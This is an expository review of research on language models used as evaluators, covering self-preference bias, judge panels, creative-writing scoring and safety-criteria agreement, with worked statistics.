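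These results are compatible with those of Roytburg and colleagues because the two controls remove different things. Roytburg's team subtracts a judge's ordinary mistakes on answers that deserved to lose, while Ansari's team removes differences in answer quality but leaves the mistakes in. An unsure judge tends to rank all answers closer to the middle, which alone would raise a weak answer. That could explain the small biases of the two Qwen models, whose answers the other judges ranked near the bottom, but not the bias of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other judges ranked Sol's answers at 4.68, close to the middle rank of 4.5, while Sol ranked them at 1.74.

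Neither study shows whether judges favor answers because they or related models wrote them, or because the answers have qualities the judges would reward in any model's work. GPT models may write and reward the same kind of medical answer, and doctors might like that kind too. The medical study appeared before physicians had finished reviewing the answers, so it shows that the judges disagree but not which judge's ranking is right.

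### Judges that underrate themselves

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that some models were biased towards their own answers and others against them. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models, and the team kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer, once in each order. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%.

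The bias score subtracts a baseline from this figure. To calculate the baseline, the team takes pairs in which both answers come from other models, designates one answer as the target and counts how often the judge chooses it in both orders. The score was +0.307 for LongCat and −0.229 for Claude. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three scored close to zero.

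Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove a judge's general preference for a certain style or length, though they intend it to. Either answer in a baseline pair can be the target, so a preference for long answers makes the judge reject the target about as often as choose it. A judge that both writes and prefers long answers would still appear to favour itself.

The team also tried to reduce the bias by having the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five choices decided the winner. This reduced bias by 31.5% on average among the models with the largest biases.

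### Yes-or-no criteria

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether 12 judges still favour their own answers when scoring against a rubric, including when a program can check every criterion. They measured how often a judge passes its own answers on criteria that the answers fail, and divided this by the same rate for unrelated models' answers. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that wrongly passes its own answers on 6% of the criteria they fail, and unrelated models' answers on 4%, has a ratio of 1.5.

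On IFEval, a test of simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most of the differences could be due to chance. The effect was clearer when judges had to decide whether programs would pass particular tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78, the open model gpt-oss-120B 5.97 and GPT-5 20.15. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so its ratio compares two low error rates.

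A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. When the team grouped programs by how often the judges misjudged them, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B fell to between 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups, so difficulty probably explains much of that model's apparent bias.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its usual leniency would predict. The excess was 10.9 points for the small Gemma 3 4B, but it was also the least accurate judge. The two Llama models showed no self-preference. These results used a majority vote of five models as the reference, not physicians' verdicts. Judges were more prone to self-preference on criteria that describe something an answer should not contain, and on criteria about communication and emergency referrals.

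Giving the judge more time to reason did not reduce self-preference. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% with default settings to about 92% with reasoning, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a more accurate judge is also fairer. Judges on IFEval showed much less self-preference when they used rubrics than when they compared two answers directly, but not clearly less than when they gave a single overall score.

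### Familiar text, recognition and labels

One proposed cause of this preference is familiarity. Text has low perplexity for a language model when the model can easily predict it. Ansari and colleagues report that Wataoka and colleagues found that judges rate low-perplexity text more highly than people do. A model can usually predict its own writing easily, so this tendency would lead it to favour its own answers even if it did not recognise them.

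*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured how predictable related models' answers are to a judge. The average log-probability was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for other answers, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Adjusting for this difference reduced the statistical effect of belonging to the same family by 61%. This doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because a feature such as clear writing could make a text both easier to predict and better. Familiarity also doesn't explain all of the preference, since Pombal and colleagues still found an average ratio of 1.48 in the programming test when they compared only the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge.

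In newer work on self-recognition, Pombal's team asked nine open models whether they had written each program. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that a model correctly recognised as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. But the recognised programs may have been more typical of the model's style, and that style could have caused both the recognition and the preference.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ideas from the same list of 200, then scored their own and one another's choices from 1 to 7. A simple classifier could still identify which model had chosen a set 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. But after the team adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness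 of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the difference was only 0.003 points. Self-preference may therefore depend more on wording and style than on the ideas a model chooses.

Labels alone changed the scores. The team took sets that the judges had previously scored about equally and labelled them either "your own selection" or "another language model". Sets labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 and the others about 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. All ten judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own.

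In the medical study, however, naming the model behind every answer slightly reduced self-preference, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Unlike the label "your own selection", a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" identifies an answer as the judge's own only if the judge links that name to itself. A named model's reputation can also influence the judge. Evaluators should still hide authorship, and above all avoid telling a judge that an answer is its own, but hiding names will not remove a preference that comes from the text.

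### Preference for related models

Awuni's team tested whether judges prefer answers from their own model family, using open models from four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts. No judge evaluated its own answers. An answer received 1 point for winning in both orders, 0.5 if the verdict changed with the order and 0 for losing in both.

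The difference between the points a judge gives its own family and the points it gives the others can reflect answer quality as well as family preference. Across the four families, this difference had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality. It was 0.620 − 0.460 = 0.160 for Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, and 0.497 − 0.501 = −0.004 for Yi, whose answers were the weakest. This measure therefore makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair, without accounting for the quality of their answers.

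The better comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge. Qwen judges gave Qwen's answers 0.620, while judges from the other three families gave them 0.544. For Yi's answers, the scores were 0.497 from Yi judges and 0.421 from the others. The difference is 0.076 in both cases, so Qwen and Yi have the same family preference. The difference was 0.084 for Gemma and 0.034 for Llama, and the average across the four families was 0.067.

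Adjusting for human preferences on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect, but this check was fairly weak because the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items. The judges' verdicts also changed in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and in 78.8% for Gemma. Those pairs count as ties and can't show any family preference, so the true preference may be larger than 0.067.

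### Panels of judges

A common remedy is to use several judges from different developers. The panel's verdict is usually the majority vote for yes-or-no criteria and pairwise choices, and the average for scores. Verga and colleagues showed in 2024 that panels of smaller, varied models could outperform a single large judge, as Kohli (2026) recounts in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

Panels reduce self-preference. In the programming test, a majority vote of judges from five families reduced the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.15 to 4.18, and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, the changes could be due to chance. Pombal and colleagues say that accurate judges, and to a lesser extent a variety of families, cause the improvement. Their regression doesn't support this, because it predicts the average bias of a panel's members rather than the bias of the panel's vote, and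 more accurate members had more bias.

Using a panel of judges reduces the effect of a model's ranking of its own answers but doesn't remove it. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Sol came fourth, with an average rank of 4.30 across all eight judges, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Leaving out each model's ranking of its own answers puts Sonnet ahead, at 4.46 to Sol's 4.68. Excluding these rankings requires no extra judging when a panel has already ranked all the answers.

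Like repeated runs of one judge, a panel adds little when its members make the same mistakes. Suppose every judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation φ. The variance of the average of k judges is then

σ² × [φ + (1 − φ)/k]

Adding judges to the panel shrinks the second term but does not change the first. Averaging also does not remove a preference that all the judges share, such as one for bullet points.

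The same formula gives the number of independent judges that would be equally reliable, called the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Kohli calculated how many independent votes (n_eff) nine judges from seven model families provided. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so n_eff was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes, and the first five judges already provided 1.96.

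The panel did little or no better than its best member on this test (MNLI), and did worse on three others:

| Test | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Prediction for nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating their error rates from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the prediction. An evaluator can't switch to the best judge either, because identifying it requires human labels.

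Even when all nine judges agreed on MNLI, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences on which people also disagreed. But on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Choosing judges from different developers made their errors only slightly less correlated. The correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Different families are still worth including because they keep one family's preference from dominating the result. Awuni and colleagues compared a panel of one judge from each of the four families to panels in which a judge shared a family with one of the two candidates. The outcome differed in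 18.5% of comparisons, though some of those differences would have occurred with any change of judges. An evaluator can find out how much a ranking depends on the panel by recalculating it with each family left out in turn.

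## Scoring creative writing

A panel of judges can reduce the influence of one model family's preferences, but it can't reward qualities that none of the judges recognize. This matters a great deal in creative writing, where a text can follow every instruction and still be dull.

### What creativity researchers measure

Psychologists commonly define a creative product as one that is both original and effective. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines a creative idea as new, surprising and valuable. A random string of words doesn't qualify because it has no value, although it is new, and neither does a competent thank-you letter, which is valuable but surprises nobody. Novelty depends on what other people have already written, and surprise and value depend on the reader, so a judge can't assess any of the three from the text alone.

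Many researchers still use tests that the psychologist Ellis Paul Torrance published in 1966. The tests score a person's answers on fluency (how many ideas), flexibility (how varied), originality (how rare) and elaboration (how detailed). Another approach is to have experts rank finished works. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo et al., 2025) cites a 1982 paper by Teresa Amabile in which expert writers largely agreed on how to rank poetry and prose.

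Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues combined these approaches in 2024. Three experts read each of 48 stories, gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of 14 dimensions derived from Torrance's tests, and explained their verdicts. Stories by professional writers did much better than stories by models.

*Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 as a judge on five of these dimensions, giving it one example verdict from the expert it had to match. GPT-5's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.24 with the experts'. It answered "no" too often and found 26% of the cases in which the expert had said "yes". The paper says that GPT-5's "yes" verdicts were almost always wrong, but the reported precision of 0.57 means that more than half were right. The paper's small trained judges reached correlations of 0.52 to 0.61. However,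 the formula for one of their inputs uses the expert's written explanation of the verdict, which an evaluator would not have for a new story.

### Two hundred stories rated blind

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) compared an automated judge with ordinary readers. They randomly selected 100 stories from WritingPrompts, a collection of amateur fiction from Reddit. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) each wrote 20 more, using other prompts from the same collection. 115 volunteers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related dimensions.

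The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, received the same definitions. In early tests it had scored all 11 dimensions at once, and the scores were too similar to distinguish a polished but unoriginal story from a rough but inventive one. The team therefore had it score each dimension in a separate conversation.

Neither the volunteers nor the judge knew who had written a story. This matters because beliefs about the author can affect ratings. *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site, describes an experiment with 1,682 people in which readers rated AI stories more highly than human-written ones, especially when they wrongly believed that a person had written them.

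These are the average scores for four of the 11 dimensions. The last column gives Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and people's on the human-written stories:

| Dimension | People: human → model stories | Judge: human → model stories | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 → 3.27 | 4.90 → 5.00 | 0.23 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 → 3.54 | 4.86 → 5.00 | 0.31 |
| Surprise | 3.20 → 3.07 | 4.77 → 4.90 | 0.01 |
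| Novelty | 3.03 → 3.18 | 4.20 → 4.90 | Not significant |

Elaboration had the highest correlation of the 11 dimensions. A judge can find detail in the text, but surprise is a reader's reaction, and the judge's scores for surprise did not indicate which stories had surprised people.

Creativity scores from people and from the judge also seem to measure different things. People's creativity scores correlated most strongly with their scores for novelty, originality, surprise and value, among others. The judge's correlated most strongly with its scores for elaboration and showed no correlation with surprise. The judge also tended to give slightly lower surprise scores to stories whose wording was harder for a language model to predict.

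The judge, Llama, wrote none of the stories, so its higher scores for the model-written ones show a preference for model-written text in general, not the self-preference that Tutone and colleagues describe. People also scored model-written stories higher on every dimension except surprise, although only the differences in authenticity and elaboration were statistically significant. The size of the gap is better evidence of bias, because it was larger for the judge than for people on nine of the 11 dimensions. On novelty, for example, the judge scored model-written stories 0.70 points higher, while people scored them 0.15 higher. The gaps in creativity were almost the same, at 0.10 for the judge and 0.11 for people, but the judge's scores left no room on the scale for a larger gap.

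### When every story gets full marks

The judge gave all 100 model-written stories a 5 for creativity, originality, value, effectiveness, elaboration and fluency. Researchers call this bunching at the top of the scale a ceiling effect.

If every story gets a 5, the scores can't rank the stories, and Kendall's tau is undefined because there are no ordered pairs to count. A developer who used this judge to find the most creative of the five models would get a five-way tie, whatever readers thought of the stories.

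The human-written stories had nearly the same problem. Their average of 4.90 over 100 stories means they lost only ten points in total. If the scores were whole numbers, at most ten stories got less than 5, and the correlation of 0.23 depends on how people rated those few. Evaluators should therefore check the spread of a judge's scores before calculating any correlation. They can often restore some spread by asking the judge to compare two stories instead of scoring each alone.

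This study's results may not generalise. Llama 3.3 70B is a single open-weight judge from 2024, and it had one of the lowest kappas on JudgeBench in the comparison of 21 judges described earlier. The human-written stories were amateur short fiction from one website. About 91% of the volunteers were native Italian speakers, and they could read the stories in Italian versions produced by language models, so some of them were rating Gemini's prose when they rated a human-written story. The judge also wasn't given the writing prompt for each story, although the definition of usefulness includes whether the story is a valid response to that prompt.

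The human scores are noisy too, because each story had only 2.2 ratings on average. If any two readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.3, the average of 2.2 ratings would have a correlation of √(2.2 × 0.3/(1 + 1.2 × 0.3)) = 0.70 with the average of a very large group of readers. For normally distributed scores, that is a Kendall's tau of about 0.49. Even a judge whose scores matched the large group's average exactly would get only 0.49, so 0.23 is weak, but less weak than it looks. Noise of this size can't explain the 0.01 for surprise.

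### Why counting words does not measure creativity

Researchers also use formulas that need no judge. One is perplexity, which is low when a language model finds a text easy to predict. For a text of N words or word fragments t₁ to t_N, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × [sum of ln P(tᵢ | all earlier words) over i])

If a model gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.83. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.83 equally likely words each time.

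Shuffling the words of a condolence message would enormously raise its perplexity, which is supposed to indicate surprise, without making the message creative. In the study by Tutone and colleagues, readers gave slightly lower ratings to stories with higher perplexity. The correlation was −0.23 for effectiveness and −0.21 for elaboration.

Two other measures count words or phrases. A distinct n-gram score divides the number of different words or word sequences in a text by its length, and a newer version corrects for longer texts repeating more. The Creativity Index is based on how much of a text appears word for word on the web. For each length from five to twelve words, it calculates the share of the text's words that are not part of any matching sequence at least that long, then adds up the shares. Its correlation with people's creativity ratings was 0.07. The distinct n-gram score had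 weak, non-significant negative correlations with ratings of surprise, originality and value.

The Creativity Index measures the originality of wording rather than ideas, so a retelling of Cinderella in unusual phrases would score higher than a new plot in common ones. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three kinds of text. The index gave higher scores to film plots by people (0.72) than to those by models (0.53). But it gave nearly the same scores to unconventional and conventional solutions to practical problems (0.76 and 0.75), and to accepted and rejected research papers (0.71 for both).

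Its results also depend on the settings. With one collection of web text, the gap between human and model plots was 0.22 when the team counted only five-word sequences and 0.09 when it counted sequences of five to eleven words.

Counting can work when the quality being scored is close to a count. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, measured elaboration in short Persian texts as the number of different words, excluding common ones such as "the". This count had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, significantly better than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge overall. However, many of these texts are a single sentence, and the raters' definition of elaboration includes richness of vocabulary. For originality, a measure that combined perplexity with distance from other texts on the same topic reached a correlation of 0.45, about as good as Claude's.

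### Film plots, research papers and Persian sentences

Lu and colleagues also tested judges, and their result on film plots was the reverse of Tutone's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave 150 human plots an average of 2.69 out of 5 and 150 model plots 2.02. But they counted a plot as creative only if it scored at least 4 for both logic and originality. Three human plots and no model plots passed, which gives an accuracy of 51%, so they concluded that the judge did little better than guessing.

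That conclusion depends on the cut-off. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, their averages and spreads imply that a randomly chosen human plot would outscore a randomly chosen model plot about 76% of the time. This judge was strict and Llama was lenient, but this judge's scores still differed between human and model plots. The test can't show whether that difference reflects creativity, because the team labelled every human plot creative and every model plot uncreative.

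The same paper's much-quoted correlation of 0.159 is between a judge's scores for the "contribution" of research papers and those of conference reviewers, so it does not concern fiction. The judge read only the introductions. The best of the models tried reached 0.234. The same judge gave consistent results across three runs only 40% of the time. On the practical problems, asking whether a solution was "unconventional" instead of "conventional" produced contradictory verdicts in about 20% of cases.

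Two studies of Persian literary texts seem to disagree about the same 200 texts, half of them by people and half by GPT-3.5. Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, reported "strong agreement" between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two human raters. A year later, Modarres and colleagues used five raters and seven judges and found limited agreement. These are the average Spearman correlations of the seven judges with the raters:

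| Dimension | Texts by people | Texts by GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Fluency | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Creativity overall | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured and how they described it. The first study's intraclass correlations for Claude ranged from 0.39 to 0.69, and "strong" overstates the lower end. GPT-4o, the other judge it tried, had a correlation of −0.26 on the fluency of human texts. The first study defined fluency as correct and natural Persian, while the second defined it as the variety of ideas. Only the second included emotion and attractiveness, on which the judges did worst.

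The Persian results are also closer to Tutone's than they look, because Kendall's tau is usually lower than Spearman's rho on the same data. For normally distributed scores, a tau of 0.23 corresponds to a rho of about 0.34, the Persian judges' average for the creativity of human texts.

Modarres and colleagues tried to improve the judges by showing them scored examples, taking a majority vote of three models and having the models debate their scores. None of these methods consistently improved the judging. Paraphrasing the question changed the results considerably. Claude's fluency scores before and after the paraphrase had a correlation of only 0.33.

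Judges have done better on research proposals. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.1 which of two proposals was more original, and gave it the closest existing paper to each. GPT-5.1 agreed with people 72.4% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 86.7% of the time (a kappa of 0.77). At the same level of chance agreement, GPT-5.1's kappa would be about 0.51. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 30 comparisons. If the sample was that small, GPT-5.1's true rate of agreement with people could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 85%.

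### Judges trained on readers' choices

An evaluator can train a judge on readers' choices instead of giving it a description of creativity. Fein and colleagues built LitBench from Reddit stories, using upvotes as the measure of quality. The test contains 2,480 pairs of stories, each pair written to the same prompt.

Raw upvotes would have been misleading, because older stories have had more time to collect them and longer stories tend to get more. The team dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs with similar totals. To correct for age, it kept a pair only if the more popular story was also the newer one. To correct for length, it then balanced the pairs so that the longer story had more upvotes in about half of them.

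On LitBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge without special training, choosing the more popular story in 73% of pairs. Small open models chose it in 56% to 60% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. An accuracy of 73% corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.46, twice what Llama reached for creativity in the Italian study. Part of that difference arises because LitBench leaves out close pairs and allows no ties.

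The team then trained much smaller models on 43,827 older pairs. Their most accurate type of judge gives each story a score r, and predicts that readers prefer story A to story B with probability

1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that readers prefer A is 73%. Training adjusts the scores so that the stories readers chose score higher. The best judge trained this way, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with readers on 78% of pairs. Selecting the pairs carefully mattered more than having many of them. A small judge trained on about a million loosely filtered pairs did worse on the test than the same model trained on the 43,827 carefully selected pairs.

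A trained judge's accuracy fell from 78% to 72% when it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds noise to judgments of narrative quality. But the reasoning used for training came from GPT-4.1, so the judges may just have learned GPT-4.1's arguments about stories.

Upvotes reflect the taste of one forum. When the team read 50 pairs, the winners often had a twist or a good joke, so a judge trained on such choices might undervalue a quiet literary story. In a further test, 46 crowdworkers tended to prefer the same new model-written stories as the trained judge, but the test compared only the stories the judge ranked highest and lowest out of 64, which are easy to tell apart.

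### Literary-sounding nonsense

A judge that usually agrees with readers can still fail badly on unusual text. Christoph Heilig, a researcher at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich, tested this with a plain passage about a man who walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He rewrote it repeatedly, adding words from categories such as the body, film noir and technical jargon, and asked GPT models to rate each version's literary quality out of 10.

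According to The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026), every model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, the newest in March 2026, consistently rated nonsense versions of a text above the plain version, even with reasoning switched on. One highly rated version begins "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". Adding nonsense to an argument also changed how the models rated it.

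Heilig had published a similar experiment in August 2025. He later noticed GPT calling some of his phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspects that OpenAI had trained the model to recognise them. If so, a judge could pass the published test and still have the weakness, so an evaluator would need to write new nonsense for each check.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, told the news agency AFP that people may not be so different from language models. Some readers do admire prose they can't follow, and human ratings of the same sentences would show how many. The risk is greater when a model is the judge, because a developer may use its scores to train the next model, which would then learn to produce more of the fashionable abstractions that the judge rewards.

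Judges respond to structure and voice as well as vocabulary. *What is Good?* (2026) tested how reasoning models scored 30 texts, from Nobel Prize winners' work to anonymous forum posts, before and after the texts were deliberately damaged. Simplifying the vocabulary lowered scores by only 0.41 points on average, while damaging the structure lowered them by 2.8 and removing the author's voice by 2.3. These results are compatible with Heilig's. A good text keeps its structure and voice when its rare words are removed, but a passage of three plain sentences has little of either, so adding rare words can make a large difference to its score.

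### Where judges do better

The clearest comparison of easy and hard criteria comes from a competition exercise in creative problem-solving. Each response deals with an imagined future in six steps, which include listing challenges, choosing one, proposing solutions and finally writing an action plan. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) scored 200 of these responses, on which two human raters had agreed closely (0.84).

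The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large disagreements more weight than small ones. The table compares three methods. In direct scoring, a judge reads the response and scores it. The trained judge is a small model trained on 70% of the human-scored responses. In the last method, one model takes notes on the response for each criterion, and a judge then scores the notes against the rubric without seeing the response.

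| Criterion | Direct scoring | Trained judge | Notes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of valid solutions | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Correct use of the chosen criteria | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
| Originality of the solutions | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Effectiveness of the plan | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Relevance of the plan | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Adequacy of the chosen problem | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Average of all 20 criteria | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.64 |

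Direct scoring worked best when the judge could count something or check it against a rule, and was nearly useless when the judge had to decide whether a plan would work or a problem was worth solving. Step-by-step reasoning did not help, and its average was 0.22. Having the judge take notes first improved results on every criterion, but judgments of worth remained among the weakest.

Originality lies in between, because a judge has to guess how common an idea is unless the evaluator supplies other work for comparison. On the stories from the 2024 Torrance-based test, direct scoring of originality reached a weighted kappa of only 0.25, which rose to 0.58 when the judge also received human-written stories for reference, and to 0.62 with notes. GPT-5.1, which agreed fairly well on research proposals, was also given the closest earlier paper in its prompt.

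But the comparison text has to suit the task. In the Persian study, the judges' verdicts depended heavily on which reference text they received, and no single one helped throughout. A sentence about longing resembles countless other possible sentences, so comparing it with just one reveals little about how rare it is. An evaluator could instead show the judge several other answers to the same prompt and ask which idea occurs least often, so that judging originality becomes partly a matter of counting.

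No such material is available for surprise, emotion or attractiveness, because the evidence for them is the reader's reaction. An evaluator therefore needs ratings or choices from the intended readers, either to score the stories directly or to train a judge. The developer of a children's story app, for example, would learn little from a judge trained on Reddit upvotes.

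## Scoring tone, safety and expert advice

Advice has to be appropriate as well as fluent and correct. Appropriateness is how well an answer fits the person who asked, the purpose of the request and the setting.

Suppose a man tells a health chatbot that he checks the stove ten times before leaving for work, and asks what is wrong with him. One reply reads, "Repeated checking is a common compulsion in obsessive-compulsive disorder. Other compulsions include washing, counting and repeating words. Treatments include exposure therapy and antidepressants, often at higher doses than for depression." Another reads, "That sounds exhausting. I can't tell the cause from one habit, but a doctor or psychologist can, and there are good treatments if you need one."

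The first reply is accurate and more detailed than the second. It would suit a student revising for a psychology exam, but it could lead a worried man to diagnose himself from one symptom. The second reply would be nearly useless to the student. A judge using a rubric for accuracy and detail would probably choose the first reply for both the student and the man.

### Agreement on six safety criteria

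Safety scores often reduce an answer to safe or unsafe. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) instead had judges apply six yes-or-no criteria: whether an answer refused the request, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and took account of the user's culture.

The team used 300 requests for advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as finance and hiring, and 56 requests involving overt harm, such as violence and crime. GPT-4o mini answered them all in English, and Google Translate produced versions in French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. The six judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3 27B and Command A. These are the English results, with raw agreement followed by Krippendorff's alpha:

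| Criterion | Regulated advice | Overt harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% (0.40) | 95.5% (0.90) |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% (0.19) | 90.2% (0.78) |
| Safety | 73.8% (−0.04) | 92.0% (0.60) |
| Warnings | 82.2% (0.13) | 80.6% (0.52) |
| Explanation | 77.1% (0.54) | 77.2% (0.52) |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% (0.19) | 53.8% (0.03) |

On the first four criteria, alpha was much higher for overt harm than for advice. It was about the same for both on explanation, and lower for overt harm on cultural sensitivity. Alpha for the safety of advice was just below zero in Arabic, Hindi and Telugu.

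Raw agreement on advice looks high because one verdict dominates. An agreement of 73.8% with an alpha of −0.04 implies that chance alone would produce about 75%. Judges who each said "safe" at random 85% of the time would agree about that often, since 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The 99.8% agreement on refusal is even less informative. It implies that only three or four of about 1,800 verdicts were "refusal", so the alpha of 0.40 depends on very few cases.

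Much of the disagreement about safety probably came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give it. Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so the study only compares the judges with one another and can't show whether Haiku was too strict or the others too lenient. Some answers stated a result, such as a predicted credit score of 700 to 750, with no warning, so Haiku's objection was at least reasonable, though a majority vote would have overruled it.

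GPT-4o mini judged the safety of advice answers it had written, and gave every answer the same verdict in all six languages. The verdicts were perfectly consistent, but they can't be used to tell which answers were safer.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini rewrite each advice answer in ten ways and asked the judges again. Agreement between each judge's own safety verdicts, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.08 for Command A to 0.65 for Haiku. The team treats the disagreement as inconsistency, but some rewrites made the advice more confident or more cautious, and a more cautious answer may be safer.

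The researchers read some of Gemini's verdicts and found that it often failed to flag missing warnings. In one case it marked an English answer safe but marked the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking a warning. Evaluators can test for this weakness by deleting the warnings from good answers and checking whether the verdicts change.

### Errors that all the judges share

If judges disagree about a clear yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, they may all be wrong in the same way. Suppose judge j gives an answer the score

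s_j = q + b + e_j

Suppose judge j gives an answer the score q + b + e_j, where q is the answer's quality, b is a preference that all the judges share, such as one for long answers, and e_j is the judge's own error. Two judges' scores for the same answer differ by e₁ − e₂. The shared preference cancels out, so comparing the scores can't reveal it.

A shared preference can make judges look more reliable. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of quality, a shared preference and the judge's own error, which are independent and have variances of 1, 1 and 0.5. The correlation between two judges is (1 + 1)/2.5 = 0.80, but the correlation between a judge and quality is only 1/√2.5 = 0.63. Without the shared preference, the correlation between judges would fall to 1/1.5 = 0.67, and the correlation with quality would rise to 1/√1.5 = 0.82.

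*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a possible case of this in ratings of tone and personality. Each of 25 models answered 20 everyday prompts five times. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the answers on five traits, but no judge rated models from its own developer. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 answers. The 25 models also described themselves by responding to 300 statements about their behaviour, 30 times each.

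The models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Adjusting for length and formatting did not remove the correlation with the judges' ratings. A developer who used self-descriptions to validate the judges would therefore have found support for them that people's ratings did not provide.

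This happened on only one of the five traits. The difference between the two correlations had a p-value of 0.042, and with five tests, at least one p-value that low would turn up by chance about one time in five. On average across traits, self-descriptions hardly matched either the judges (0.13) or people (0.09).

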